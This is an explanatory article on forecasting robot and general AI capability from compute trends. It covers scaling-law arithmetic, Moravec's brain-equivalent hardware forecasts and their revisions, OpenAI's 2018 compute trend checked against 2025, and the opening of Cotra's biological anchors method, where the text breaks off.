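# Forecasting robot capability from training-compute trends

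## How a compute projection for robots is made

Forecasting robot capability from training-compute trends means estimating when robots will manage some kind of work, such as folding laundry, from growth in the computing power used to train the models that control them. Forecasters start with computing power because it is easier to measure than robot skill. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) points out that robotics has no standard benchmark for comparing results from different studies. A forecaster therefore extends the trend in computing power and converts it into an estimate of robot skill.

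A compute projection for robots depends on how much compute there will be at a given date and how that compute will translate into capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on AI in general, also separates these two questions. It treats the first as more tractable because compute has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer.

### The terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. In robotics, training produces a policy, which is the program or model that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements.

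Running the policy also takes computation, and a robot that cannot rely on a distant data centre has to do it on its own processor. This on-board compute is a rate, measured in FLOP per second, while training compute is a total number of FLOP. Suppose a robot's processor performs 10^13 FLOP per second and the robot needs a new movement ten times a second. Each movement can then use at most 10^12 FLOP, and a policy that needs more is too slow for this robot, however long it was trained. The formulas below do not include on-board compute.

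A robot foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular robot tasks. Often they start from an existing language, image or video model. The compute used to train that earlier model is called upstream compute, and the compute used to train for robot control is called robot-specific compute. The total depends heavily on whether a forecaster includes upstream compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, includes it in its 2025 data on robot manipulation whenever the earlier model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) affect what the robot does. For RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot model from 2023, Epoch AI counts the compute for a vision-language model and for the two older models from which Google built that vision-language model. It leaves out compute that developers use to generate training data or run simulations.

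The training data come largely from teleoperation and simulation. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely while software records the demonstration. The amount of data grows only in proportion to human time, and Sartor and Thompson note that each robot can collect at most 24 hours of data per day. In simulation, the robot practises in a virtual environment, so the amount of data grows with compute. Policies trained in simulation tend to do worse on a real robot, which researchers call the sim-to-real gap.

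Finally, transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A policy can fail much more often on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, so forecasters have to specify which failure rate they are predicting.

### Steps one and two: fit the line, extend the line

In an invented example, the largest training run for a towel-folding robot took 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP four years ago and takes 10^20 FLOP today, about 81 times as much. Since 81 is 3^4, training compute has tripled every year, so the yearly growth factor, g, is 3.

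Plotted directly, such growth is a curve that hugs the axis and then shoots up. The logarithm of compute gives a straight line:

log C(t) = log C0 + t·log g

Projected compute t years from now is C0 × g^t, where C0 is compute today and g is the factor by which compute grows each year. The first step is to estimate g by using linear regression to fit a line to the logarithm of compute in past training runs. In the towel example, the base-10 logarithm rises by 0.48 a year, so g is 10^0.48, or about 3. Epoch AI uses this procedure for robot manipulation models, and its fitted line shows training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025.

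The second step extends the line past the last data point:

C(t) = C0·g^t

In two years the towel-folders train with 9 × 10^20 FLOP, and in five years with 2.4 × 10^22.

A forecaster can also split g into its causes and project each one separately. Better hardware and higher spending on it have together multiplied the compute of the largest AI training runs by about 4 a year over the last decade, according to *From AGI to ASI*. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance. Multiplying all three factors gives the growth of "effective compute", which the paper estimates at about 10-fold a year for AI in general. In the towel case, if better algorithms halved the compute requirement every year, g would rise from 3 to 6.

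### Step three: convert compute into error

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. For compute the usual form is

error = A·C^(−γ) + E

The scaling exponent γ sets how fast the error falls, A sets its starting level, and E is the error floor, which more compute does not remove. Sartor and Thompson fit this form to robot results but write it as (F/C)^γ + E, so A = F^γ. Their error is 100 minus the success rate in percent. γ is always positive here, although they report exponents with a minus sign.

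Suppose the towel robot fails on 40% of its attempts today, γ is 0.2 and the floor is zero. With C at 10^20, C^(−γ) is 1/10,000, so A must be 400,000 for the formula to give 40.

The exponent for compute often hides two others. Zhang, Shen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, set out the form that comes from language models, in which the error depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of data D:

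error = E + a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

Training takes about 6·N·D FLOP. For any given amount of compute, some split between model size N and data D minimizes the error. At that split, both N and D grow as powers of C, and the formula reduces to the compute law above with γ = αβ/(α + β). For language models, a 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI uses central values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give a γ of about 0.15. The compute law therefore applies only if the amount of data grows along with compute. With Epoch AI's values, a thousandfold increase in compute goes with about 44 times as much data.

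*RoboJEPA* (2026) shows how researchers get the points for such a fit. It studies world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will see next if the robot makes certain movements. The researchers calculated training compute by counting the FLOP of every operation in one training step and multiplying by the number of steps. They tested each model on scenes it had not seen, from a real robot and from a simulator, by giving it a first observation and the recorded movements and having it predict nine steps ahead. At each level of compute, they kept only the lowest error among models of different sizes. No single size was best throughout, so the resulting curve combines results from different sizes. The error measures the distance between the prediction and the recording, so it can fall without a robot completing any task.

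### Step four: choose the error that counts as capable

The last input, which someone has to choose, is the highest failure rate at which the robot still counts as able to do the job. One failure in ten might be acceptable for handling towels in a laundry with staff nearby, but Sartor and Thompson observe that industrial and home uses often require success rates above 99%.

The date also depends on what "able" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects society. The four-step chain estimates when the capability first exists. Language models did the review's primary drafting under the researchers' direction.

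With the target fixed, the waiting time follows from the formulas already given. Set E to zero. The error today is A·C0^(−γ). After t years compute is C0·g^t, so the error is

A·(C0·g^t)^(−γ) = (error now)·g^(−γt)

Set this equal to the error wanted, take logarithms on both sides and solve for t:

t = ln(error now / error wanted) / (γ·ln g)

| Symbol | Meaning | Towel robot |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | training compute today | 10^20 FLOP |
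| g | growth factor per year | 3 |
| γ | scaling exponent | 0.2 |
| A | constant that fixes the starting level | 400,000 |
| E | error floor | 0 |
| error now | failures per 100 attempts today | 40 |
| error wanted | failures per 100 attempts that count as capable | 10 |
| t | waiting time | 6.3 years |

Dividing ln 4 (1.386) by 0.2 × 1.099 (0.220) gives 6.3 years. Over that time, training compute grows by a factor of 4^(1/0.2) = 4^5 = 1,024.

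C0 and A have dropped out of the formula, so only the ratio of the two errors matters. Going from 40% to 20% takes about 3.2 years, the same as going from 2% to 1%. Lowering the target from 10% failures to 1% moves the date from 6.3 years away to 16.8.

The exponent matters just as much. If γ is 0.1, the wait doubles from 6.3 to 12.6 years, and the necessary growth in compute rises from about a thousandfold to about a millionfold. Faster growth has a weaker effect because the wait depends on the logarithm of g. Doubling g to 6 shortens the original 6.3-year wait to 3.9 years, and halving that wait would take a g of 9.

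A floor above zero lengthens the wait because only the part of the error above the floor shrinks. The ratio becomes (error now − E) / (error wanted − E). With a floor of 8%, the towel robot's error has to fall from 32 points above the floor to 2 points above it, a factor of 16 instead of 4, and the wait is again 12.6 years. With a floor of 10% or more, no amount of compute is enough to reach the target.

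### The threshold method

Another method gets a date from a compute trend without using the error curve. The forecaster sets a required amount of compute, T, and estimates the year in which developers will be able to afford it. Sarma and colleagues describe this as typical of compute-based forecasts of general AI, with T usually taken from an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity.

Suppose a brain-based argument puts the requirement for towel-folding at 10^22 FLOP. A developer spends $1,000 on training today and a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP, which makes 10^20. If the budget doubles every year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute every year, affordable compute triples annually. The wait is

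t = ln(T / C0) / ln g

or 4.2 years.

Epoch AI's 2023 model is a full projection of this kind for "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. For each future year, it multiplies projected spending on the largest training run by the FLOP a dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms, then compares the result with the compute that transformative AI is estimated to require. It starts from a $61 million run in 2023 at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

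In the model, spending levels off as it nears a maximum share of the world's economic output, and algorithmic gains level off towards a limit too. Since nobody knows the right inputs, the program draws them at random many times and reports the share of runs that meet the requirement by each year. The median year was 2029, with 10% of runs meeting the requirement by 2025 and 90% by 2084. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the output as its overall view of when such AI will arrive.

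Epoch AI took its compute requirement from a scaling law for language models instead of from the brain, which shows how close the two methods are. In the towel case, the error law gives a requirement of 1,024 times today's compute. Using that ratio as T / C0 in the threshold formula gives 6.3 years, the same as the four-step chain. Forecasters mainly disagree about whether to take T from a measured curve for the task or from an analogy with something that can already do it.

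Some forecasters leave compute out of the calculation and extend a trend in measured capability instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this for general AI models, using a score built from many benchmarks, and projects a score of about 4.4 by October 2028, a rise of 1.8 over three years. The paper calls this forecast naive and warns that slower growth in training compute could slow the trend, so the forecast still depends indirectly on compute.

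### What each step assumes

1. Growth continues. The towel forecast needs compute to triple every year for 6.3 years. If the FLOP a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, the training budget has to end up about 80 times as large as today's.

2. Compute is the scarce input. Data, robots and on-board processors have to keep up with whatever the larger training runs need. *Physical AI* puts part of this more precisely: the usual argument for dividing compute between model and data takes every unit of data as equally informative and compute as the only cost. If something else runs short first, the result is a compute overhang, compute that developers could already use but that current data and methods cannot turn into capability.

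3. The law holds outside the measured range. In the invented case the measurements end at 10^20 FLOP, and the answer lies at 10^23. The forecaster is assuming that neither γ nor E changes on the way. *RoboJEPA* also considers a formula in which the exponent itself changes with compute, and with a formula of that kind the waiting time above no longer applies.

4. Measured error stands for usefulness. If the error is a prediction error, a lower value has to mean a robot that completes more tasks. If it is already a failure rate, the test tasks have to resemble the work that people want done, in the places where they want it done, and one failure has to matter about as much as another. A dropped towel and a broken lamp each count as one.

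## Hans Moravec's robot forecasts, 1974–2004

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon, applied the threshold method to robots for three decades. He estimated how fast a computer must be to do the work of a brain, then used the falling price of computing to predict the year when a robot builder could afford a computer that fast. He published new versions every few years, so his forecasts can be compared with each other and with what happened.

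Moravec measures computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. One instruction is a small piece of work, such as adding two ten-digit numbers. His forecasts therefore concern on-board compute, not training compute.

### From a retina to a brain

The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec started there because biologists understood it fairly well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

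1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one motion.
2. The retina makes such detections for about a million patches of the image, which comes to 100 million instructions per image.
3. It processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS.

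100 × 10^6 × 10 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second

A year later he used weight instead of volume. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry, which gives 75 million MIPS. He rounded this up to 100 million.

The first three steps rest on observations. The fourth assumes that a gram of brain computes as much as a gram of retina, which Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called a "risky extrapolation". Anders Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 paper, objected that the retina is a highly optimised flat sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could compute far more. He also wanted to scale by the number of neurons. By his count the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, but on these numbers it is too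 large. When he counted signals between groups of cortical neurons instead, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec answered that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so volume is the better guide. He accepted that scaling from the retina might give an estimate that is too high or too low.

These estimates run from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a factor of 10,000. Computing per dollar would take about 13 years to grow by that factor if it doubled every year, or about 27 years if it doubled every two years.

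Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs use about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction. A brain estimate ten times as large would have fitted equally well if Kasparov were assumed to apply a three-hundredth.

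### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that robots still performed poorly in 1990 because robotics had not benefited from the decades-long fall in the price of computing. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

In the early 1960s, AI laboratories had some of the largest computers in existence. Then funding shrank, and for most of the 1970s they worked on ageing PDP-10 mainframes that delivered just under 1 MIPS. In the 1980s, the number of research groups grew, and as prices fell they bought more computers instead of faster ones. A $100,000 Vax and, later, a $10,000 Sun-3 workstation each delivered about 1 MIPS. From 1990, the computing power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998.

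Robots did improve at about that time. Around 1980 the Stanford Cart, a camera-carrying vehicle linked to a 1-MIPS mainframe, took five hours to cover 30 metres of obstacle course. In the early 1990s, robots with 10-MIPS processors mapped corridors while driving along them. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle, Navlab V, drove itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States. By 2000 Moravec's own group was building detailed three-dimensional maps with 1,000 MIPS.

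The timing fits Moravec's claim, but software improved along with hardware. Moravec reports that in 1992 he found programming tricks that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional mapping by a factor of a hundred. Hardware that doubled in speed every year would have taken almost seven years to produce the same gain. The MIPS ratings are also imprecise. His 1998 paper uses the long Navlab trips to illustrate what 100 MIPS can do, but a year later he wrote that Navlab V ran on a 25-MIPS laptop.

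Moravec's doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had challenged Moravec's emphasis on computing power as early as 1976. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that existing computers were a million times less powerful than the brain. McCarthy (1976) replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* that present computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and that existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the power. He conceded that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase.

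He also proposed a test, based on the fact that a slow computer can do the same work as a fast one given more time. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed was all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to show a slow program that could see.

For some skills, programs existed that worked but were too slow to be useful. Moravec's 1998 paper mentions programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS to find parts in a jumbled bin. He inferred that 10,000 MIPS would be enough for practical use. This is good evidence that compute was the limit for bin-picking, but he had no comparable evidence for cleaning a kitchen.

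### Hanson's question

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress depends on the speed of the median researcher's machine or that of the largest machine any researcher can use. If it depends on the median machine, funders could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. If it depends on the largest machine, Moravec had to show that its speed also stagnated between 1960 and 1990, but Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, a type of parallel supercomputer, before 1990.

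Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. In 1992 he had tried a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, programming it in half a dozen ways, but never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it for his robot program, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He calculated that moving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would give each remaining site a hundred times the computing power, "about a seven year advantage", but said the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%.

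Hanson pointed out that by this logic the cut would still have been worth it. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but maintained that computer power determined the rate of progress under current circumstances. Ten days after his first reply, he built a small model of his intuition. It assumes that a baseline computer does 100 MIPS in year 1, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. Spending on computers stays at $100 million a year, however many researchers share it.

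| Researchers | Computing power of each, relative to the baseline | Year in which human-level AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

This is the threshold formula with g = 2. A millionfold gap takes 19.9 years to close, or 13.3 for a researcher who starts with a hundred times the power. Firing 99% of the field therefore saves only 6.6 years, provided the ten researchers who remain make all the discoveries themselves. Moravec did not believe they could, because ten people cannot do enough trial and error. Hanson answered that the model needed a "production function", a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers can complete with machines of a given speed. He noted that without a penalty for crowding, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

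Hanson's point seriously weakens the case for the forecast date. If people have to run experiments on fast enough hardware before anything works, the last stage of the work can begin only when that hardware becomes affordable, and it could still take decades.

Hanson also questioned the examples. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had improved along with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by compute, and had worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Moravec called this a giant mistake, since most human skill is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He thereby conceded much of Hanson's point, because faster processors do not supply that knowledge.

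### The revisions

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives his own history of the forecasts.

| When | Operations per second needed | How he got the figure | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | switching in the brain compared with switching in circuits | about a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars, in about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | the same | a supercomputer, in about 20 years |
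| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | retina, scaled up by number of neurons | a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | retina, scaled up by volume | a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The requirement rose a hundredfold, but the change in the last column matters more. In 1974 Moravec assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, and in his next forecast he assumed an effort like that put into weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had given up on both and was waiting for the price to fall to what an ordinary buyer would pay.

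Moravec's forecast from the end of the 1970s was quite good on hardware. About 20 years later, in 1998, the largest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS, or a few times 10^12 instructions per second. They cost tens of millions of dollars, and their owners used them for physical simulations. Nobody had built a human-level machine on them, but nobody had seriously tried, and by then Moravec thought they were too small for it.

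In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) explained why robot builders had not used supercomputers sooner. A computer that drives a vehicle replaces a human driver whose work is worth perhaps $10 an hour, but supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. Forecasting robot capability therefore requires estimating the price of computing as well as its speed.

Moravec's boldest date, 1986, is missing from the 2004 account. In his 1976 essay, he expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million small computers by 1986, putting human equivalence within reach. His 1998 paper puts the price of 1 MIPS in 1990 at $1,000. At that price, a million dollars bought about a thousand small computers, the same number he had thought it could buy in 1976.

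### The price of computing

For the 1998 paper, Moravec plotted computing power per dollar for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Computing power per dollar doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the 1990s. These rates are equivalent to yearly growth factors of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.

In 1999 Moravec estimated that a typical personal computer had a millionth of the brain's power, a gap of 20 doublings. Closing it would take 20 years at the fastest of the three doubling rates, 30 at the middle one and 40 at the slowest. He wrote that it would take "about 30 or 40 years" at the present pace, although the pace he had just described for the 1990s would close the gap in 20.

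Moravec was right to allow more time. In 1999 he cited an Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and delivered a little over 500 MIPS. In a later edition of the same article, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), the laptop cost $1,099 and delivered about 10,000 MIPS. Computing per dollar had grown roughly 29-fold in nine years, doubling every 1.9 years. Yearly doubling would have produced a 512-fold gain. At the slower rate, a laptop of about that price would reach 100 million MIPS around 2033. This estimate rests on only two laptops, but it is close to his forecast of a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

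### Lizard, mouse, monkey, human

Moravec expected robots to reach human ability in stages. *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 *Scientific American* article, describes four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines that run different programs for different chores. It gives dates only for the lizard and human stages. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) had dated all four, and the table includes its 1991 dates for comparison.

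| Generation | MIPS (1999) | Date (1999) | Date (1991) | Did the hardware arrive? | Did the capability arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard: almost any simple chore, if programmed for it | 5,000 | 2010 | 2000–2010 | yes, by 2008 | no |
| Mouse: adapts and can be trained on the job | 100,000 | none | 2010–2020 | yes, by 2025 | in part |
| Monkey: learns quickly by rehearsing in simulation | 5 million | none | 2020–2030 | only in low-precision operations | in part |
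| Human: abstracts and generalises | 100 million | 2040 | 2030–2040 | only in low-precision operations | not yet due |

The lizard stage is the clearest test because its date has passed. The hardware arrived early, and by 2008 a cheap laptop had twice the stage's 5,000 MIPS. Seegrid, which Moravec co-founded, had sold its first dozen robots by late 2007. They ran at about 5,000 MIPS and towed loads through factories and warehouses along routes that a person had shown them once.

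In 1999, Moravec predicted that by 2010 robots would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Robots did vacuum by then, but the popular Roomba moved at random and sensed only nearby obstacles, so it depended little on the computing power on which he had based the date. Seegrid's machines made deliveries in a loose sense. *Robots are narrowing the gap with humans* (Boyd, 2009) listed robots that could peel bananas, steer cars through city traffic or play the violin, and companies at a Boston conference that month demonstrated a robot gardener and a robot receptionist. But each job needed a different machine. In 2010 there was no person-sized robot that could do almost any simple chore, and robots still had difficulty with unfamiliar homes and objects in 2026.

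Moravec repeatedly raised his estimate of the computing power needed for a robot comparable to a lizard, from 1,000 MIPS in 1991 to 5,000 in 1999, 10,000 in 2003 and 20,000 in 2008. He also moved the expected date to 2020 in 2003, then back to 2010 in 2008. His estimate for a robot that could reliably find its way through unfamiliar surroundings, which he compared to a guppy, rose from 1,000 MIPS in 1999 to 10,000 in 2008. In both cases, ordinary computers had passed the old figure before he published the new one.

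Raising an estimate after the evidence comes in is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Moravec wrote that if he was wrong about computing power, people would someday find skills that robots could not master even with as much computing power as the whole brain. That test works only if the estimate of the brain's computing power stays fixed.

Moravec's forecasts for the mouse and monkey stages were partly correct, because developers now routinely train robot policies, often in simulation. But he had imagined more ambitious machines, first a household robot that learned from its own mishaps and later one whose simulator also covered what objects are for and what people want.

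### A robot computer from 2025

Nvidia began selling the Jetson AGX Thor developer kit, a computer for robots, in August 2025 for $3,499. The company rates it at 2,070 trillion operations per second, about 20 times Moravec's figure for the brain.

The rating counts operations on 4-bit floating-point numbers, each of which can take only 16 values. It also assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications in a neural network because they involve zeros. Without that assumption, the rating is about 1,035 trillion. The ten-digit numbers in Moravec's definition take 34 bits each, so one of these operations does much less than one of his instructions.

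The kit also has a conventional processor, with 14 cores running at up to 2.6 billion cycles a second. If each core completes about three instructions per cycle, the total is around 110,000 MIPS, roughly what Moravec estimated for a mouse. He held that computers and brains both need about a megabyte of memory for every MIPS, so the kit's 128 gigabytes would correspond to 128,000 MIPS, a similar figure. He estimated that a human brain needs 100 million megabytes, almost 800 times as much as the kit has.

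The same computer therefore matches a mouse brain by one count and 20 human brains by another. For vision, the right figure is probably somewhere in between, since edge detection does not need ten-digit numbers and neural networks tolerate low-precision ones. The claim that Moravec's hardware forecast came true early relies on the 4-bit figure.

### Training and other omissions

The retina estimate leaves out training compute. In the 1998 paper, Moravec imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer in a robot, that would work through large training sets and copy the results into many robots. He never estimated how long they would have to run, so his dates don't account for training. A factory machine a thousand times as fast as his brain estimate would perform about 3 × 10^24 instructions in a year. Later brain-based forecasts of AI tried to estimate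 the total compute needed for training directly.

Moravec told Hanson that bigger AI systems would also need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it. He expected sales of robot vacuum cleaners to fund robots with arms, whose sales would fund more capable robots. His forecast for 2010 required that industry to grow quickly, regardless of computer prices.

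He tried once to estimate the engineering work separately. In the 2003 article he noted that evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and that robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, engineers would need about 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry. This estimate at least allows time for design, but it assumes that the time evolution needed for a step indicates how hard that step will be for engineers.

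A figure in MIPS also doesn't show how often a robot fails. Moravec knew from experience that customers sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs or got lost. They wanted six months without trouble. In the 1990s, the best robots that planned their own routes could navigate office corridors for days before becoming confused. To meet the customers' standard, they had to become tens of times more reliable. With a scaling law for failure rates, a forecaster could at least estimate how much more compute that might take.

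## Two compute forecasts for AI in general: OpenAI's 2018 trend and Cotra's 2020 report

Moravec's dates left out training compute, but later forecasters of AI in general made it their main input. OpenAI fitted a trend line to training compute in 2018. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, combined a projection of compute with an estimate of how much human-level AI would need. Neither forecast is about robots, but robot projections use the same steps, and enough time has passed to check most of the inputs to these two forecasts.

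### OpenAI's fifteen systems

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plots the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems from 2012 to 2017. Its headline figure is a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, an image classifier trained in under six days on two graphics processors, to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. On the best-fitting line, compute doubles every 3.4 months. That is a yearly growth factor, g, of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, which OpenAI rounds to 10.

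OpenAI estimated compute in two ways. When a paper described the network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise it multiplied the number of processors by their rated speed and the training time, usually assuming that the program used a third of the rated speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of 2 or 3, which is accurate enough to show a 300,000-fold increase in compute.

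The growth came mostly from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors, while a later project used 800. OpenAI believed that the hardware behind even the largest runs of 2018 had cost only single-digit millions of dollars.

OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that past trends could not show how long the growth in compute would last. But it thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, since companies could afford many more chips and the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing hardware.

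In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012. Someone who fitted a line in 2011 would not have predicted the faster growth that followed. The older data also fit poorly with Moravec's account of AI programs being stuck at 1 MIPS for three decades, because OpenAI saw little effect of AI's lean years on training compute. This evidence is weak, however, because the chart has only three systems from before 1990 and OpenAI estimated the older points only to an order of magnitude.

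### The warning about money

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) estimated how long anyone could afford such growth. Carey assumed that compute was growing about tenfold a year and that the price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the preliminary runs.

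| Who pays | Most it could spend on one experiment | Growth must stop within |
|---|---|---|
| One of the largest technology companies | $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 years |
| The US government, at 1% of GDP | $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 years |
| The US government, with new chips that cut prices a further thousandfold | $200 billion | 8.2–10.2 years |

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had recently told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction because, by his own figures, private companies would have to stop keeping up with the trend before then.

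Carey presented his dates as upper limits, and growth broke off much earlier. AlphaGo Zero took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23, according to Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Extending OpenAI's trend to the middle of 2020 gives 10^26. Developers had not run out of money. Cotra estimated that the most expensive training run in any paper published by 2020, for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, had cost about $1 million. A budget ceiling gives only the latest date at which growth can stop, because developers can stop raising their budgets long before they reach it.

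### The line extended to July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and, in September 2026, still listed it as the largest known training run. Extending OpenAI's line from AlphaGo Zero to the same month goes as follows:

1. AlphaGo Zero, October 2017: 1,860 petaflop/s-days × 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP = 1.61 × 10^23 FLOP
2. October 2017 to July 2025: 93 months
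3. 93 / 3.4 = 27.35 doublings, and 2^27.35 = 1.71 × 10^8
4. 1.61 × 10^23 × 1.71 × 10^8 = 2.75 × 10^31 FLOP

The line is too high by a factor of 55,000. With OpenAI's rounded figure of tenfold growth a year, the factor is still 18,000.

A training run of 2.75 × 10^31 FLOP, the size on OpenAI's trend line, was never possible. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. At a third of that speed, the site could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 25 days, but the run on OpenAI's line would take 3,800 years. At the 2023 price in Epoch AI's forecasting model, 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, it would cost $69 trillion, more than half of the world's annual economic output.

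From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, record training compute grew about 3,100-fold, or 2.8-fold a year. Growth was faster in the second part of that period. Epoch AI finds that the compute of frontier language models has grown roughly 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. But even a forecaster who knew this rate in 2017 and applied it to AlphaGo Zero would have predicted 4 × 10^28 FLOP for July 2025, which is 84 times the actual record. AlphaGo Zero used so much more compute than other systems of its time that other developers needed years to catch up, and a projection that starts from such an outlier comes out too high even if its growth rate is right.

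Carey's calculation also applies to the present trend. At the 2023 price, Grok 4's compute costs about $1.25 billion. If compute grows 5-fold a year and its price halves every two and a half years, spending must grow 3.8-fold a year. It would reach 1% of US GDP, now about $300 billion, after roughly four years, in 2029. Halving the price of compute would delay this by only about half a year.

### From brains to a compute requirement

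OpenAI's trend covers only how much compute there will be, while Cotra also estimated how much would be enough for transformative AI (TAI). She circulated *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* as a draft in September 2020 and described its numbers as "very much in flux" in her accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). The report estimates when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that she used that date as a proxy for the arrival of TAI, which could come sooner or later.

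The central part of the report goes from the speed of the brain to a total for training:

1. The brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP per second, with a median of 10^15. This is ten times the figure that Moravec got from the retina.
2. A model built with the methods of 2020 makes poorer use of its computation than a brain does, so Cotra multiplied by ten and got 10^16 FLOP per second.
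3. In neural networks of that time, this much computation goes with about 3 × 10^14 parameters.
4. A scaling law based mainly on language models gives the number of training examples for a model of this size, about 10^13.
5. Each example lasts for a time H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. It is the time the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

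training compute = 10^16 × 10^13 × H = 10^29 × H FLOP

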